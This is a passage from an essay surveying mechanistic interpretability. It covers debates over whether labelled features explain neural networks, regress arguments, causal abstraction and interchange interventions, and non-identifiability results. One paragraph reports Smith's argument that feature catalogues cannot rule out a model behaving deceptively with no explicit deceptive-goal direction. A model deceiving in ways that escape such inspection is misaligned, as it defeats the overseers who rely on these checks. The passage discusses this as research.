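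Hewitt and colleagues disagree with Olah about how much detail an explanation needs. They doubt that an exhaustive map of features and circuits would be enough, because biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it in any meaningful way. They think a good word leaves out most of the detail.

### A feature as part of a circuit

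Defenders of features can answer the charge of circularity by arguing that a feature explains through its connections, so we should judge it as part of a circuit. This is a better answer than any definition or new name. Olah had already written that a variable's meaning comes from how a program's operations use it.

Calling h2 the "both" feature would explain the small network's output no better than "exactly one" did. The counting account explained the output by describing how h2 combines with h1. In a language model, the corresponding account would trace the Arabic feature back to features for particular letters and common words, and forward to the tokens it makes more likely. The incoming connections would explain how the network recognises Arabic, and replacing the name "Arabic feature" with a number would not weaken the explanation.

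Each feature now gets its meaning from other features, but the chain starts from the input tokens and ends with the probabilities of the next token. We understand both without looking inside the network, so the explanation need not be circular.

Circuits also provide an independent test of a feature's interpretation. Bricken and colleagues require that we can interpret both when a feature is active and how it affects later layers, and that the two interpretations agree. Because an SAE's training ignores the model's output, they could use a feature's effects on the output as a check. Unlike the experiment on the "exactly one" direction, this check can fail, for example if an SAE's Arabic direction doesn't affect Arabic tokens in the output.

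Olah describes how tracing a circuit could correct a mistaken conclusion from a linear probe. Image classifiers often contain a detector for dog heads. The layer before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very accurately, so a linear probe will find a "dog detector" there too. Tracing the connections would show that the network hasn't yet combined the parts at that layer. Olah thinks researchers could, with effort, check any claim about a model this way, although each statement about a circuit covers much less than the model's overall behaviour.

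Anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that a labelled feature is an explanation by itself. Bricken and colleagues say much the same when they call decomposition "just the beginning" of the work. The reply succeeds only if researchers can find actual circuits and those circuits provide explanations that terminate. Researchers have since traced some circuits in large language models, including one that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

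### Who has changed position

Some of the researchers behind the toy models had become more cautious by 2023. The features in those small networks were real, but Bricken and colleagues took an "agnostic position" on whether models in general consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did think that similar features in different models suggested that features have some existence beyond a single model.

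By 2025 the case for features no longer depended on treating them as directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe features as entities that researchers must posit and discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles, without committing to how a network represents them. Evidence against sparse autoencoders therefore does not undermine their view, but the view gives researchers less guidance on where to look for features.

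Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at Google DeepMind, criticised the strongest version of the view in a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. This version holds that the whole computation consists of features, each with its own direction and a meaning people can understand in isolation. Smith read a picture that Olah and colleagues published in July 2024 as a statement of it. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. He also reported that far fewer researchers by then treated an SAE's features as the true variables of a model, though people still found them useful for exploration and debugging. This is his impression of the field, and he claims some credit for predicting the change.

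## The case that a feature only postpones the explanation

In his 2024 essay, Smith thought that saying a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" tells us something about the format in which the network holds the information, but defers the question of how the network computes it. Anyone who defends features as parts of circuits can accept that and trace the feature's inputs. Smith's more damaging claim was that some of a network's knowledge may not be held in any feature, in which case a researcher could trace every feature and still miss it.

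### What the strong hypothesis adds

The view Smith criticizes combines two claims. The first is the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks represent things as directions in their activations. Its weak form says this is true of some of what a network represents, rather than all of it as in the strong form. The second is *monosemanticity*, that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand without knowing the rest of the network.

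Either claim could be true without the other. A network might compute entirely with directions, many of which mean nothing to people. Or it might compute entirely with concepts people understand but store them in a more complicated format than directions. If the strong form and monosemanticity both hold, a long enough list of directions and their meanings would describe the whole computation.

Researchers have found many directions that seem to represent something, and Smith considered this good evidence for the weak form. It is poor evidence for the strong form, because a search for readable directions can succeed even if those directions account for only a tenth of the network's computation.

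Smith also doubted that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of many breeds, and it isn't obvious whether a network should have separate directions for dogs and greyhounds. Adding columns to an SAE could make things worse, because it could use them to learn more merged directions like the one for Arabic news reports, such as one for every combination of colour and shape. With enough columns, it could memorise every example in its training data.

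### The argument in steps

The essay is conversational, and Smith later wished he had enumerated its points. Its main argument can be reconstructed as follows.

1. To recognise Arabic, a network has to work out whether its input is Arabic. If we say only that its Arabic direction becomes active, we leave that work out.
2. If we explain the work by another part that already recognises Arabic, the same question arises about that part.
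3. The network does produce an answer, so the chain must end somewhere. It ends in processes that get the right result although no part of them stands for the knowledge they embody.
4. A network can therefore have knowledge that isn't written down in any of its internal states.
5. A catalogue of directions and their meanings would omit this knowledge, so it may be incomplete however long it is.

Smith illustrates the second step with a chess player choosing a legal move. We might expect her to have a mental picture of the board, but explaining her choice by saying that she consults this picture only moves the problem from the real board to the mental one. She might then look up a stored rule about how knights move, or she might have a collection of habits and shortcuts that keep her moves consistent with the rule without containing it.

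The first three steps apply Dennett's point about inner agents to features. In his later review, Smith put most weight on these steps and wrote that the objection was "likely always fatal" to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, he asked, how does the feature understand the concept? He thought it more defensible to claim that directions are the network's main internal format, without assuming that people can read them, but he remained sceptical of that too.

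### Knowledge that is not written down

The fourth step relies on a distinction from Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes Dennett's definition of explicit representation. Information is explicit in a system if the functionally relevant place contains a physical object, such as a string of symbols, that has an interpretation and that some mechanism in the system can read. A number in a spreadsheet cell qualifies, because formulas can read it.

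Dennett called information *implicit* if it follows logically from what is explicit. A database that lists Cairo as a city in Egypt and Egypt as a country in Africa implicitly contains the fact that Cairo is in Africa. *Tacit* knowledge is neither stored nor implied by anything stored. For example, a pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without using a stored statement of them. Dennett admitted that his definition of tacit knowledge was only "impressionistic".

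The network of three hidden units contains both explicit and tacit information. When x1 and x2 are both 1, h2 is 1, and the output unit receives that value, so the information that both inputs are on is explicit. The rule that the network should then subtract 2 is tacit, because it exists only as a weight and no unit receives that weight as an input.

One worry is that tacit knowledge is too easy to ascribe. Planets move according to Kepler's laws, but nobody wants to say that planets know them. Chandler suggests that a calculator differs from a planet because it has a function, which is to produce correct sums, and it can fail to do so. This explains why we credit the calculator with knowledge of arithmetic, but it makes the ascription depend on what we take the system to be for.

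The distinction also shows where a defender of features can resist the fifth step. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of computations on symbols in the head, and that a thought can cause behaviour only if it is represented explicitly. But he did not require every rule to be explicit. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) explains that if every rule had to be explicit, applying one would require another, and so on without end. For Fodor, the rules ultimately run on hardwired processes that operate on explicit representations.

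A defender of the strong hypothesis can likewise say that every variable in a network is a direction and that the weights contain the operations on those variables. The regress refutes the idea that a catalogue of variables is enough, since the catalogue would also have to include the operations, but it does not refute this position. To do that, Smith needs a case in which something guides a system's behaviour without being the value of any variable.

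### Preferences that come from search

Smith's best example is AlphaZero. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because it searched two hundred moves ahead and the positions that followed A had a higher expected value. Smith grants that some variable presumably records the choice, but that variable doesn't contain the reasons for it. The reasons lie in the whole search, and there may be no part of the program where we could find them.

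Fodor could reply that everything the search used was explicit, since the program computed a value for each position it evaluated. That is true of the program's variables, but a human expert wants a reason like "A traps the bishop", and no variable in the search has to correspond to that reason. The example is therefore better evidence against a readable catalogue than against the claim that every variable is explicit.

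In an earlier chess example from Dennett, a programmer said that a program thinks it should get its queen out early, though nothing in the program referred to queens and earliness together. Chandler reports a mechanism that the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed for such a case. The program prefers to move low-ranking pieces first, but it also prefers aggressive moves. Low-ranking pieces can rarely make aggressive moves early in a game, so the queen tends to come out. We would find no "queen out early" variable in this program, even though it reliably brings its queen out early.

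Fodor and Cummins both treated the queen case as procedural knowledge, while Chandler would call it a tacit desire. Neither name explains the behaviour. "It tacitly wants its queen out early" is as empty as the sleeping virtue if our only evidence is that the program keeps bringing its queen out early. Cummins's two preferences do explain the behaviour, because we could change one and predict that the program would stop doing this. Explanations that appeal to tacit knowledge are therefore as open to the regress as those that appeal to features.

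Smith concluded that researchers who try to make a model safe by listing its features can't rule out deception just because they find no direction for a deceptive goal. A model might act deceptively without such a direction, just as bacteria behave in ways that promote their own reproduction without any internal statement of that goal. The chess programs show only that such a case is possible. Smith wrote that he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model.

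### The loop counter and meaning as use

Another of Smith's examples is a variable that is explicit but has no meaning outside the program. For instance, a program can multiply whole numbers by repeated addition. To compute 3 × 4, it adds 4 to a running total three times, while a counter goes from 1 to 3 so that the program stops after the third addition. The counter takes the same values for 3 × 90, and it passes through 2 in every problem whose first number is at least 2.

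An interpretability researcher who collected the problems in which the counter reached 2 would have nearly all of the problems, so a label based on them would be useless. Someone who has read the program understands the counter at once. The example is consistent with the strong linear hypothesis, because a network could easily represent a counter as a direction. But it is evidence against monosemanticity, and against judging a feature by the passages that activate it most. Smith could not rule out that every feature in a language model has a meaning in terms of inputs or outputs, but he thought this would be surprising unless a single pass through the network can only do shallow computations.

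Smith had encountered a milder version of the problem in his own work on Pythia, a family of small language models. He was studying how they handle relative clauses, as in "the keys that the man holds are", where the verb has to agree with "keys", not "man". Several SAE features seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural. Judging by the passages that most strongly activated them, many of these features seemed to have a narrower meaning. Smith didn't think this meant they had a narrower meaning within the circuit, where they marked number.

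He concluded, paraphrasing Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. In his later review he wrote that researchers should study functions to understand representations, rather than the reverse, because functions give representations their meaning. On this view, circuits may come first, and some of them may produce features. This is close to Olah's remark that a variable gets its meaning from the operations that use it, though he and Olah differ over whether every important computation has such variables.

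### The vehicle and what it carries

Philosophers have separate words for two things that interpretability researchers call a feature. The *vehicle* is the internal state that does the representing, such as a direction, and the *content* is what it represents, such as Arabic text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often conflate the two. Vehicles cause other vehicles to become active and eventually produce the output, while contents help us understand why that sequence of causes is useful.

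This partly answers the question in Smith's review. As a vehicle, the Arabic direction only has to become active under the right conditions and affect later steps in the right way, and both can have an ordinary mechanical explanation. It doesn't have to understand Arabic, just as the ink in the word "Cairo" doesn't have to know where Cairo is. The regress begins when a researcher uses the content to explain the vehicle, for example by saying that the direction becomes active *because* it means Arabic.

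We still need to know what gives a vehicle one content and not another. Williams and colleagues ask why a state represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers disagree about whether the answer lies in the inputs that activate the vehicle, the behaviour it leads to, or its relations to other vehicles. Researchers who label a feature from the passages that activate it most are in effect assuming that inputs determine content, and Smith's loop counter is a case where that assumption fails.

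In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) raises a more general regress. Wu asks how any physical system first comes to have states with content, and examines five theories of mind. One theory explains a state's content by evolution, which favoured the state because it guided behaviour well. But Wu argues that a state can guide behaviour in the relevant sense only in an organism that already uses it as a representation. According to Wu, the other four theories also presuppose a system that already represents things, at least when used to explain how representation began.

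An obvious objection is that every explanation stops somewhere. Wu answers with a comparison from biology. Early geneticists could use genes to explain inheritance without knowing what genes were made of, but nobody could explain the first replicator by appealing to replication. Similarly, the Arabic feature can explain why a prompt with one Arabic proverb got a reply in Arabic, but it can't explain how the network recognises Arabic at all.

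But Wu's argument is about theories of mind, and interpretability researchers can usually set it aside. They can explain how a network separates Arabic from other text without knowing why any physical state represents anything. If their explanation starts with characters and ends with a signal that is strong on Arabic, they have explained the ability, whether or not the signal counts as a representation.

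### Chains that end in pixels

A chain of explanations is a regress only if each step leaves as much unexplained as before. Biologists explain a reflex by neurons firing, and the firing by ion channels opening and closing. Williams and colleagues treat this nesting of mechanisms as normal in science. A feature that postpones an explanation is harmless if someone can supply the rest of the chain, down to tokens or pixels.

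Olah and colleagues at OpenAI gave the best early example in 2020 and 2021. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found a family of ten units in one layer that detect curves. Each responds most to a curve of a particular orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. They then traced the weights back towards the image to find out how the units detect curves.

Units in the first layer respond to edges. In simplified form, such a unit adds the brightness of three pixels on the right of a small patch and subtracts the brightness of three on the left. The result is 3 if the right side is white (1) and the left is black (0), and 0 if the patch is uniform. The following layers combine edges into lines and slight curves. An arch detector then adds up evidence for a rising line on the left, a flat one at the top and a falling one on the right. It has negative weights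 for lines and curves that run the wrong way at each of those places, so a straight line or an upside-down arch gives a low total.

None of the edge units can detect an arch, and the last step is a weighted sum, so the explanation ends there. The researchers also tested their account by using it to set the weights of new curve detectors by hand, and these responded to curves much as the learned ones did. The test could have failed, for instance if the learned detectors had depended on some texture that usually accompanies curves. The account also fits Smith's view that function comes first, because the weights between the features encode how an arch is put together, and the explanation would lose nothing without the label "curve detector".

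This success came a few layers from the pixels, in units that mostly had one function each. In a later layer, the same researchers traced a car detector to units that detected windows and wheels, and it responded more strongly when the windows were above the wheels. But in the next layer, the network spread the car signal over several units that mainly detected dogs. The chain of explanations was harder to follow there, though it had not become a regress.

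Published accounts of language models differ in how much of the chain they supply. Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic feature in a one-layer model. They compared its activity with a score for how much more likely the text would be if it were in Arabic script, and they checked that the feature made Arabic tokens more likely in the output. These are good tests of the feature's label and effects, but they don't show the steps by which the model recognizes Arabic script. The circuit that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin does start at the tokens, but the researchers who first traced it held fixed the pattern by which the model moves information between tokens, so their account did not explain that pattern.

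How much the explanation leaves out in the Arabic case depends on what the feature responds to. Smith distinguishes a feature that only detects Arabic letters from one that is also sensitive to grammar. For the first kind, each token made of Arabic letters could simply add to the signal, and the explanation would end in a list of tokens. If the network also has to exclude Persian, it could subtract something for the letters that Persian adds to the alphabet. Neither list is enough by itself to recognise Arabic. A feature that responds to grammar would need a much longer explanation, which Smith expects to be much harder to give in mechanical terms.

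### Replies from the essay's readers

In the comments below the essay, one interpretability researcher gave a reason to expect networks to use directions. If a network has to make a decision at some layer, a boundary in activation space separates the two outcomes, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is the one that matters. This is a reasonable argument about decisions, but it gives no reason to think that everything the network does before a decision also uses single directions. Smith replied that the question was empirical, and that the best evidence for directions was the number of convincing examples, such as the direction that controls refusals.

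Another reader tested steering on a large set of concepts and found that it worked poorly for many of them. The reader took this as weak evidence that models don't represent those concepts as directions. Steering could also fail for other reasons, for example because the experimenters found the wrong direction.

In a further reply, a reader asked whether anyone could ever tell that the strong hypothesis is false. If a researcher finds many SAE entries that she can't label, the network may do part of its work without directions, or it may use directions throughout but for concepts that people don't have. The reader thought that existing techniques could not yet distinguish the two cases, and others asked whether any experiment could. One suggested that the field first needs a definition of a feature that does not depend on human interpretation.

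Smith thought researchers could tell the cases apart, but they would have to find a structure that clearly does a job in the network's algorithm and isn't a direction. He cited work showing that some features need more than one dimension. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and Monday is at 0°, then Tuesday is at about 51° and Sunday at about 309°. Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate along the axis through Monday, about 0.62, so the model needs a second coordinate to distinguish them. Counting forward two days means moving about 103° around the circle.

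A defender can answer that the feature is the circle, or the plane that contains it. Smith expected this reply, and said that people often rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely. He still counted the circle as evidence against independent one-dimensional features, the version of the hypothesis specific enough about what a network should contain that an experiment could contradict it.

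## The case for intervention, and why it can leave several explanations standing

For most of the field's history, as Šekrst and Geld point out, researchers have checked their explanations by intervening. On this view, a feature explains a behaviour only if changing the feature changes the output in the way the explanation predicts. This rule puts Woodward's theory of causes into practice. For example, if a signal stands for Arabic, replacing it with a signal for Greek should make the model write Greek. If the model wrote gibberish instead, the change would have had an effect, but not the one the explanation predicted.

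### When a state represents something

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property. The system must use that information to perform its task. And it must be possible, in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

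A probe can establish the first criterion, but the second needs an intervention. Harding adds the third because people want to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose researchers train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. This requires an internal state that can stand for "verb" even when the word is a noun. A signal defined only by what it responds to could never be wrong, so it couldn't explain the mistake. An experimenter could test the explanation by resetting the signal to its usual value for nouns and checking whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

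Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for different theories of representation, and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient. Other papers drop the third criterion, misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps a requirement of use but calls misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation doesn't need to include misrepresentation.

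### Swapping states in a network and in an algorithm

Harding's criteria apply to one property at a time. *Causal abstraction* tests a whole algorithm. The idea, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define it, is that a simple algorithm describes a network if we can map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. In practice, researchers test this by swapping states between runs. Let V be one of the algorithm's variables and h_V the part of the network's activation that the map assigns to it. For any two inputs x and x′, the map must satisfy

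Network(x, with h_V taken from x′) = Algorithm(x, with V taken from x′).

One of their tasks is to say whether two pairs either both match or both don't, written (a = b) = (c = d). A natural algorithm first computes L, whether a equals b, and R, whether c equals d, and then compares L with R. On AABC, L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no". On ABCD, L is false. If we copy L from ABCD into the run on AABC, L and R are both false and the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". A researcher who has correctly located L in the network should be able to copy that part of the activation from the ABCD run into the AABC run and change the network's answer from "no" to "yes". The percentage of such swaps on which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

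Variables seldom line up with single neurons, so researchers usually have to search for the map. In *distributed alignment search*, developed by Geiger and colleagues, a training procedure rotates the activation space until swaps along certain directions produce the outputs the algorithm would give. Researchers then measure accuracy on held-out swaps.

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed an earlier test of the same kind, called *causal scrubbing*. A hypothesis about a network implies that some changes to the network's activations shouldn't affect the behaviour being explained. The experimenter makes those changes by substituting activations from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

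### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have gone from Dallas to Austin directly, or through an intermediate step that identified the state as Texas. The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features contribute to one another, and found that a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Šekrst and Geld, who treat the experiment as the best available standard, stress that the graph was only a hypothesis at this stage. The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature and inserted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

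Suppressing the Texas feature would have been weak evidence on its own, because many kinds of damage can make a model lose a correct answer. If Texas is an intermediate step, the swap should produce one particular wrong answer. If the model had gone straight from Dallas to Austin, the swap should have made no difference. The explanation also makes progress by Dennett's standard, since neither finding the state nor naming its capital is enough by itself to answer the question. It doesn't explain how the model carries out each of those steps.

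The swap does not rule out a rival explanation, because it would have had the same result if the first feature stood for "the answer is Austin" and the second for "the answer is Sacramento". Asking the model for the largest city in the state that contains Dallas would help distinguish the two explanations. If the features stand for states, the same swap should change "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

Lindsey and colleagues found the features in a *replacement model* rather than in Claude itself. A replacement model is a more readable network that researchers train to imitate part of the original and then study in its place. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is designed to make its individual components visible. Researchers accept such a model as faithful if its outputs match the original's. Šekrst and Geld object that two mechanisms with the same outputs pass this test equally well,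 even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. They compare the replacement to a model organism in biology, where researchers study one species and draw conclusions about another because they assume the two are similar.

The intervention partly answers this objection, because the experimenters measured its effect in the original model, and Claude itself produced "Sacramento". A replacement that misrepresented Claude's computation would tend to predict effects that did not appear in Claude's answers. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the check reduces the problem without removing it, since the features still belong to the transcoder. The check also takes a lot of effort, because someone has to train the transcoder and then do a great deal of work on each graph, which covers only one prompt.

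### Many explanations of one small network

Nobody can list and test every possible explanation of how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this for networks with a handful of neurons. They trained their first network, which had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one input is 1. They then followed the two main strategies used in interpretability research.

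One strategy is to find the circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each one with all other neurons and connections removed. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

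There are so many readings because a reading only has to sort a neuron's values into 0s and 1s. In the network of three hidden units, for example, the neuron h1 counts how many of x1 and x2 are 1. If we read a count of 1 or 2 as 1, the neuron computes "or". If we read only a count of 2 as 1, it computes "and". The neurons that depend on h1 then need different readings, so the number of combinations grows quickly.

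The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. The first computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", and answers yes if both are true. The second computes "A without B" and "B without A", and answers yes if either is true. They found 159 ways to map these algorithms onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. When several incompatible explanations pass the same test like this, the problem is called *non-identifiability*.

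The larger figure, 45,543, comes from a weaker test, because a circuit that works alone may not be what the full network relies on. The 159 mappings are a bigger problem for the case for intervention, since each one passed every swap. Some of them may be compatible, however. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network could do the same calculation in both places. Two different algorithms that each account for the same output are harder to reconcile.

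When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. It is therefore hard to extrapolate to language models, which have far more neurons but also far more to compute.

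In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but think anyone who believes this has to show why.

### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues' mappings linked groups of neurons to logic gates. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, at least for swaps between values that real inputs produce. The proof needs five assumptions:

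1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Every layer preserves enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves a different activation, then a map can identify the input from the activation and look up the value that each of the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map has to return an activation to the network, and it can return one that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. Such a map is a lookup table that contains the algorithm, so the algorithm matches the network perfectly, but the match is no evidence of how the network works. An explanation that relies on such a map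 isn't independent, because the procedure that fitted the map supplied everything the test measures.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train maps of this kind. They used a task called *indirect object identification*, in which a model must complete a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name, Juana. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. They looked for this variable in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

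With non-linear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network succeeds. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but interchange accuracy was nearly perfect with the most complex map throughout training. With linear maps, it followed the model's performance much more closely and was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

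The complex maps passed the test on held-out examples, so the usual check for overfitting did not reveal the problem. They failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. A map that captured a general "first or second person" variable should have worked for any names.

### A patch through a dormant path

Linear maps can mislead as well, even when they consist of a single direction. To patch along a direction v, an experimenter changes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

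h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v,

where h comes from the current run, h′ from another run, and v has length 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network that just copies its input. Given a number x, its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x.

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit also records x, but it has no connection to the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it *disconnected*. The second unit could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it *dormant*. If we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), from a run on 5 into a run on 1, the hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch gives the same output as a run on 5, even though this direction doesn't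 carry x through the network. Its correlation with x comes from the disconnected unit, its effect on the output comes from the dormant unit, and in a normal run nothing passes from one to the other.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had traced a circuit for this task and found that a block of 3,072 neurons in the eighth layer contributed very little. The block's output has 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside the block have no effect on that output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to fit one direction inside this block and another in the running total to which every layer adds its update. Each direction was supposed to carry the order of the two names, so patching along it from a sentence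 with the names reversed should make the model choose the wrong name.

| Patched part | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neuron block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Fitted direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Fitted direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

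A drop of 100% means that, on average, the patch erased the model's preference. Removing the disconnected part of the direction in the block eliminated most of that direction's effect, even though the disconnected part can't influence the output. The direction in the running total kept nearly all of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as faithful to the model's computation.

The group that developed distributed alignment search disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), arguing that good directions also fail the test. In the copying network, the third unit carries the signal, but part of its direction is disconnected too, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part shrinks the direction to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead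 of 5.

This figure depends on leaving the shrunken direction at its new length. If we stretch it back to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because in a network with a single output, whatever is left after removing the disconnected part points along the output weights. On either calculation, the test can't separate the misleading direction from the good one in this network. Makelov and colleagues had admitted in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in such a simple example, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions.

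The two sides agree on the measurements in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that patching the neuron block flipped about 4% of answers, while patching the running total flipped about 70%. They take the 4% to mean that the search found nothing in the neuron block, so there is no illusion to explain. They also distrust the measure in the table's middle column. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the preference has dropped by about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually share such a job, and that three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

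The deeper disagreement is about what an intervention should reveal. Wu and colleagues see a dormant path as a fact about the network that a good method should be able to find. This is reasonable if we want to know what someone could make the network do. But a path that ordinary text never activates doesn't explain how the network handles ordinary text.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The most direct remedy is to restrict the maps. A linear map can't act as an arbitrary lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues advise using one if there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. But this assumes part of what a researcher may have hoped to discover, and Sutter and colleagues ask what causal abstraction could teach us about how networks encode information if it depends on an assumption about that encoding. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which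 suggests that they too can learn the task. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from the map.

Another remedy is to require several different tests. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest that researchers should also have to show why the parts they leave out don't matter. Neuroscientists have combined interventions to choose between explanations that a single intervention could not distinguish. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. The activity that held the plan might have depended on each half of the brain separately, on two redundant copies, or on the halves supporting each other. When experimenters briefly silenced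 one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either half can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other.

Some philosophers of science would accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may not care which of two successful explanations is true. The comparison with mechanics has limits because the two formulations agree about every possible experiment, while two explanations of a network may agree only about the experiments run so far. If one explanation places a calculation in neurons that the other ignores, a researcher can look for an intervention on those neurons that would distinguish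 the two explanations.

It may also be enough for explanations to agree only in part. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size, while the components implementing it changed. In such cases, researchers can be confident about the algorithm without knowing its unique location. The same reasoning might apply to SAE dictionaries that differ between training runs, if they have something in common.

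The last proposal is to claim only what the evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next. They use a model's refusals as an example. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, that layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, the change affects refusals on the prompts tested. It doesn't follow that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change would work against new ways of tricking the model. Claims at the highest level are about what would have happened on one particular prompt under an intervention that nobody carried out.

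Joshi and colleagues want researchers to report every explanation that their experiments can't distinguish. They compare these explanations to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. By this standard, the Dallas experiment supports the claim that replacing one feature with another changed the model's answer to one question as predicted. Researchers would have to try another question to find out whether the feature stands for Texas or for something narrower.

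### Effective features that restate the behaviour

Even if only one explanation survives, it may explain very little. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts at a time, so that patching along it would make a model give the second fact's answer to a question about the first. Wu and colleagues objected that the direction then matches an algorithm that just returns the answer. This algorithm is a causal abstraction of any model that returns an answer, because if its only variable is the answer, and the map assigns that variable to the network's output, every swap will succeed. The "exactly one" direction in the network with three hidden units passed its test for the same reason.

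A successful swap, like the ablation of the Arabic signal, is evidence only about the steps that come after a feature. The Texas feature still explains something because Texas is in neither the question nor the answer, so the explanation divides the task into two steps. An Arabic feature that passed every swap would not divide the task of recognising Arabic. To divide that task, an experimenter would have to intervene on earlier signals and predict how each change affects the Arabic feature.

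## The case for ending the explanation in the weights

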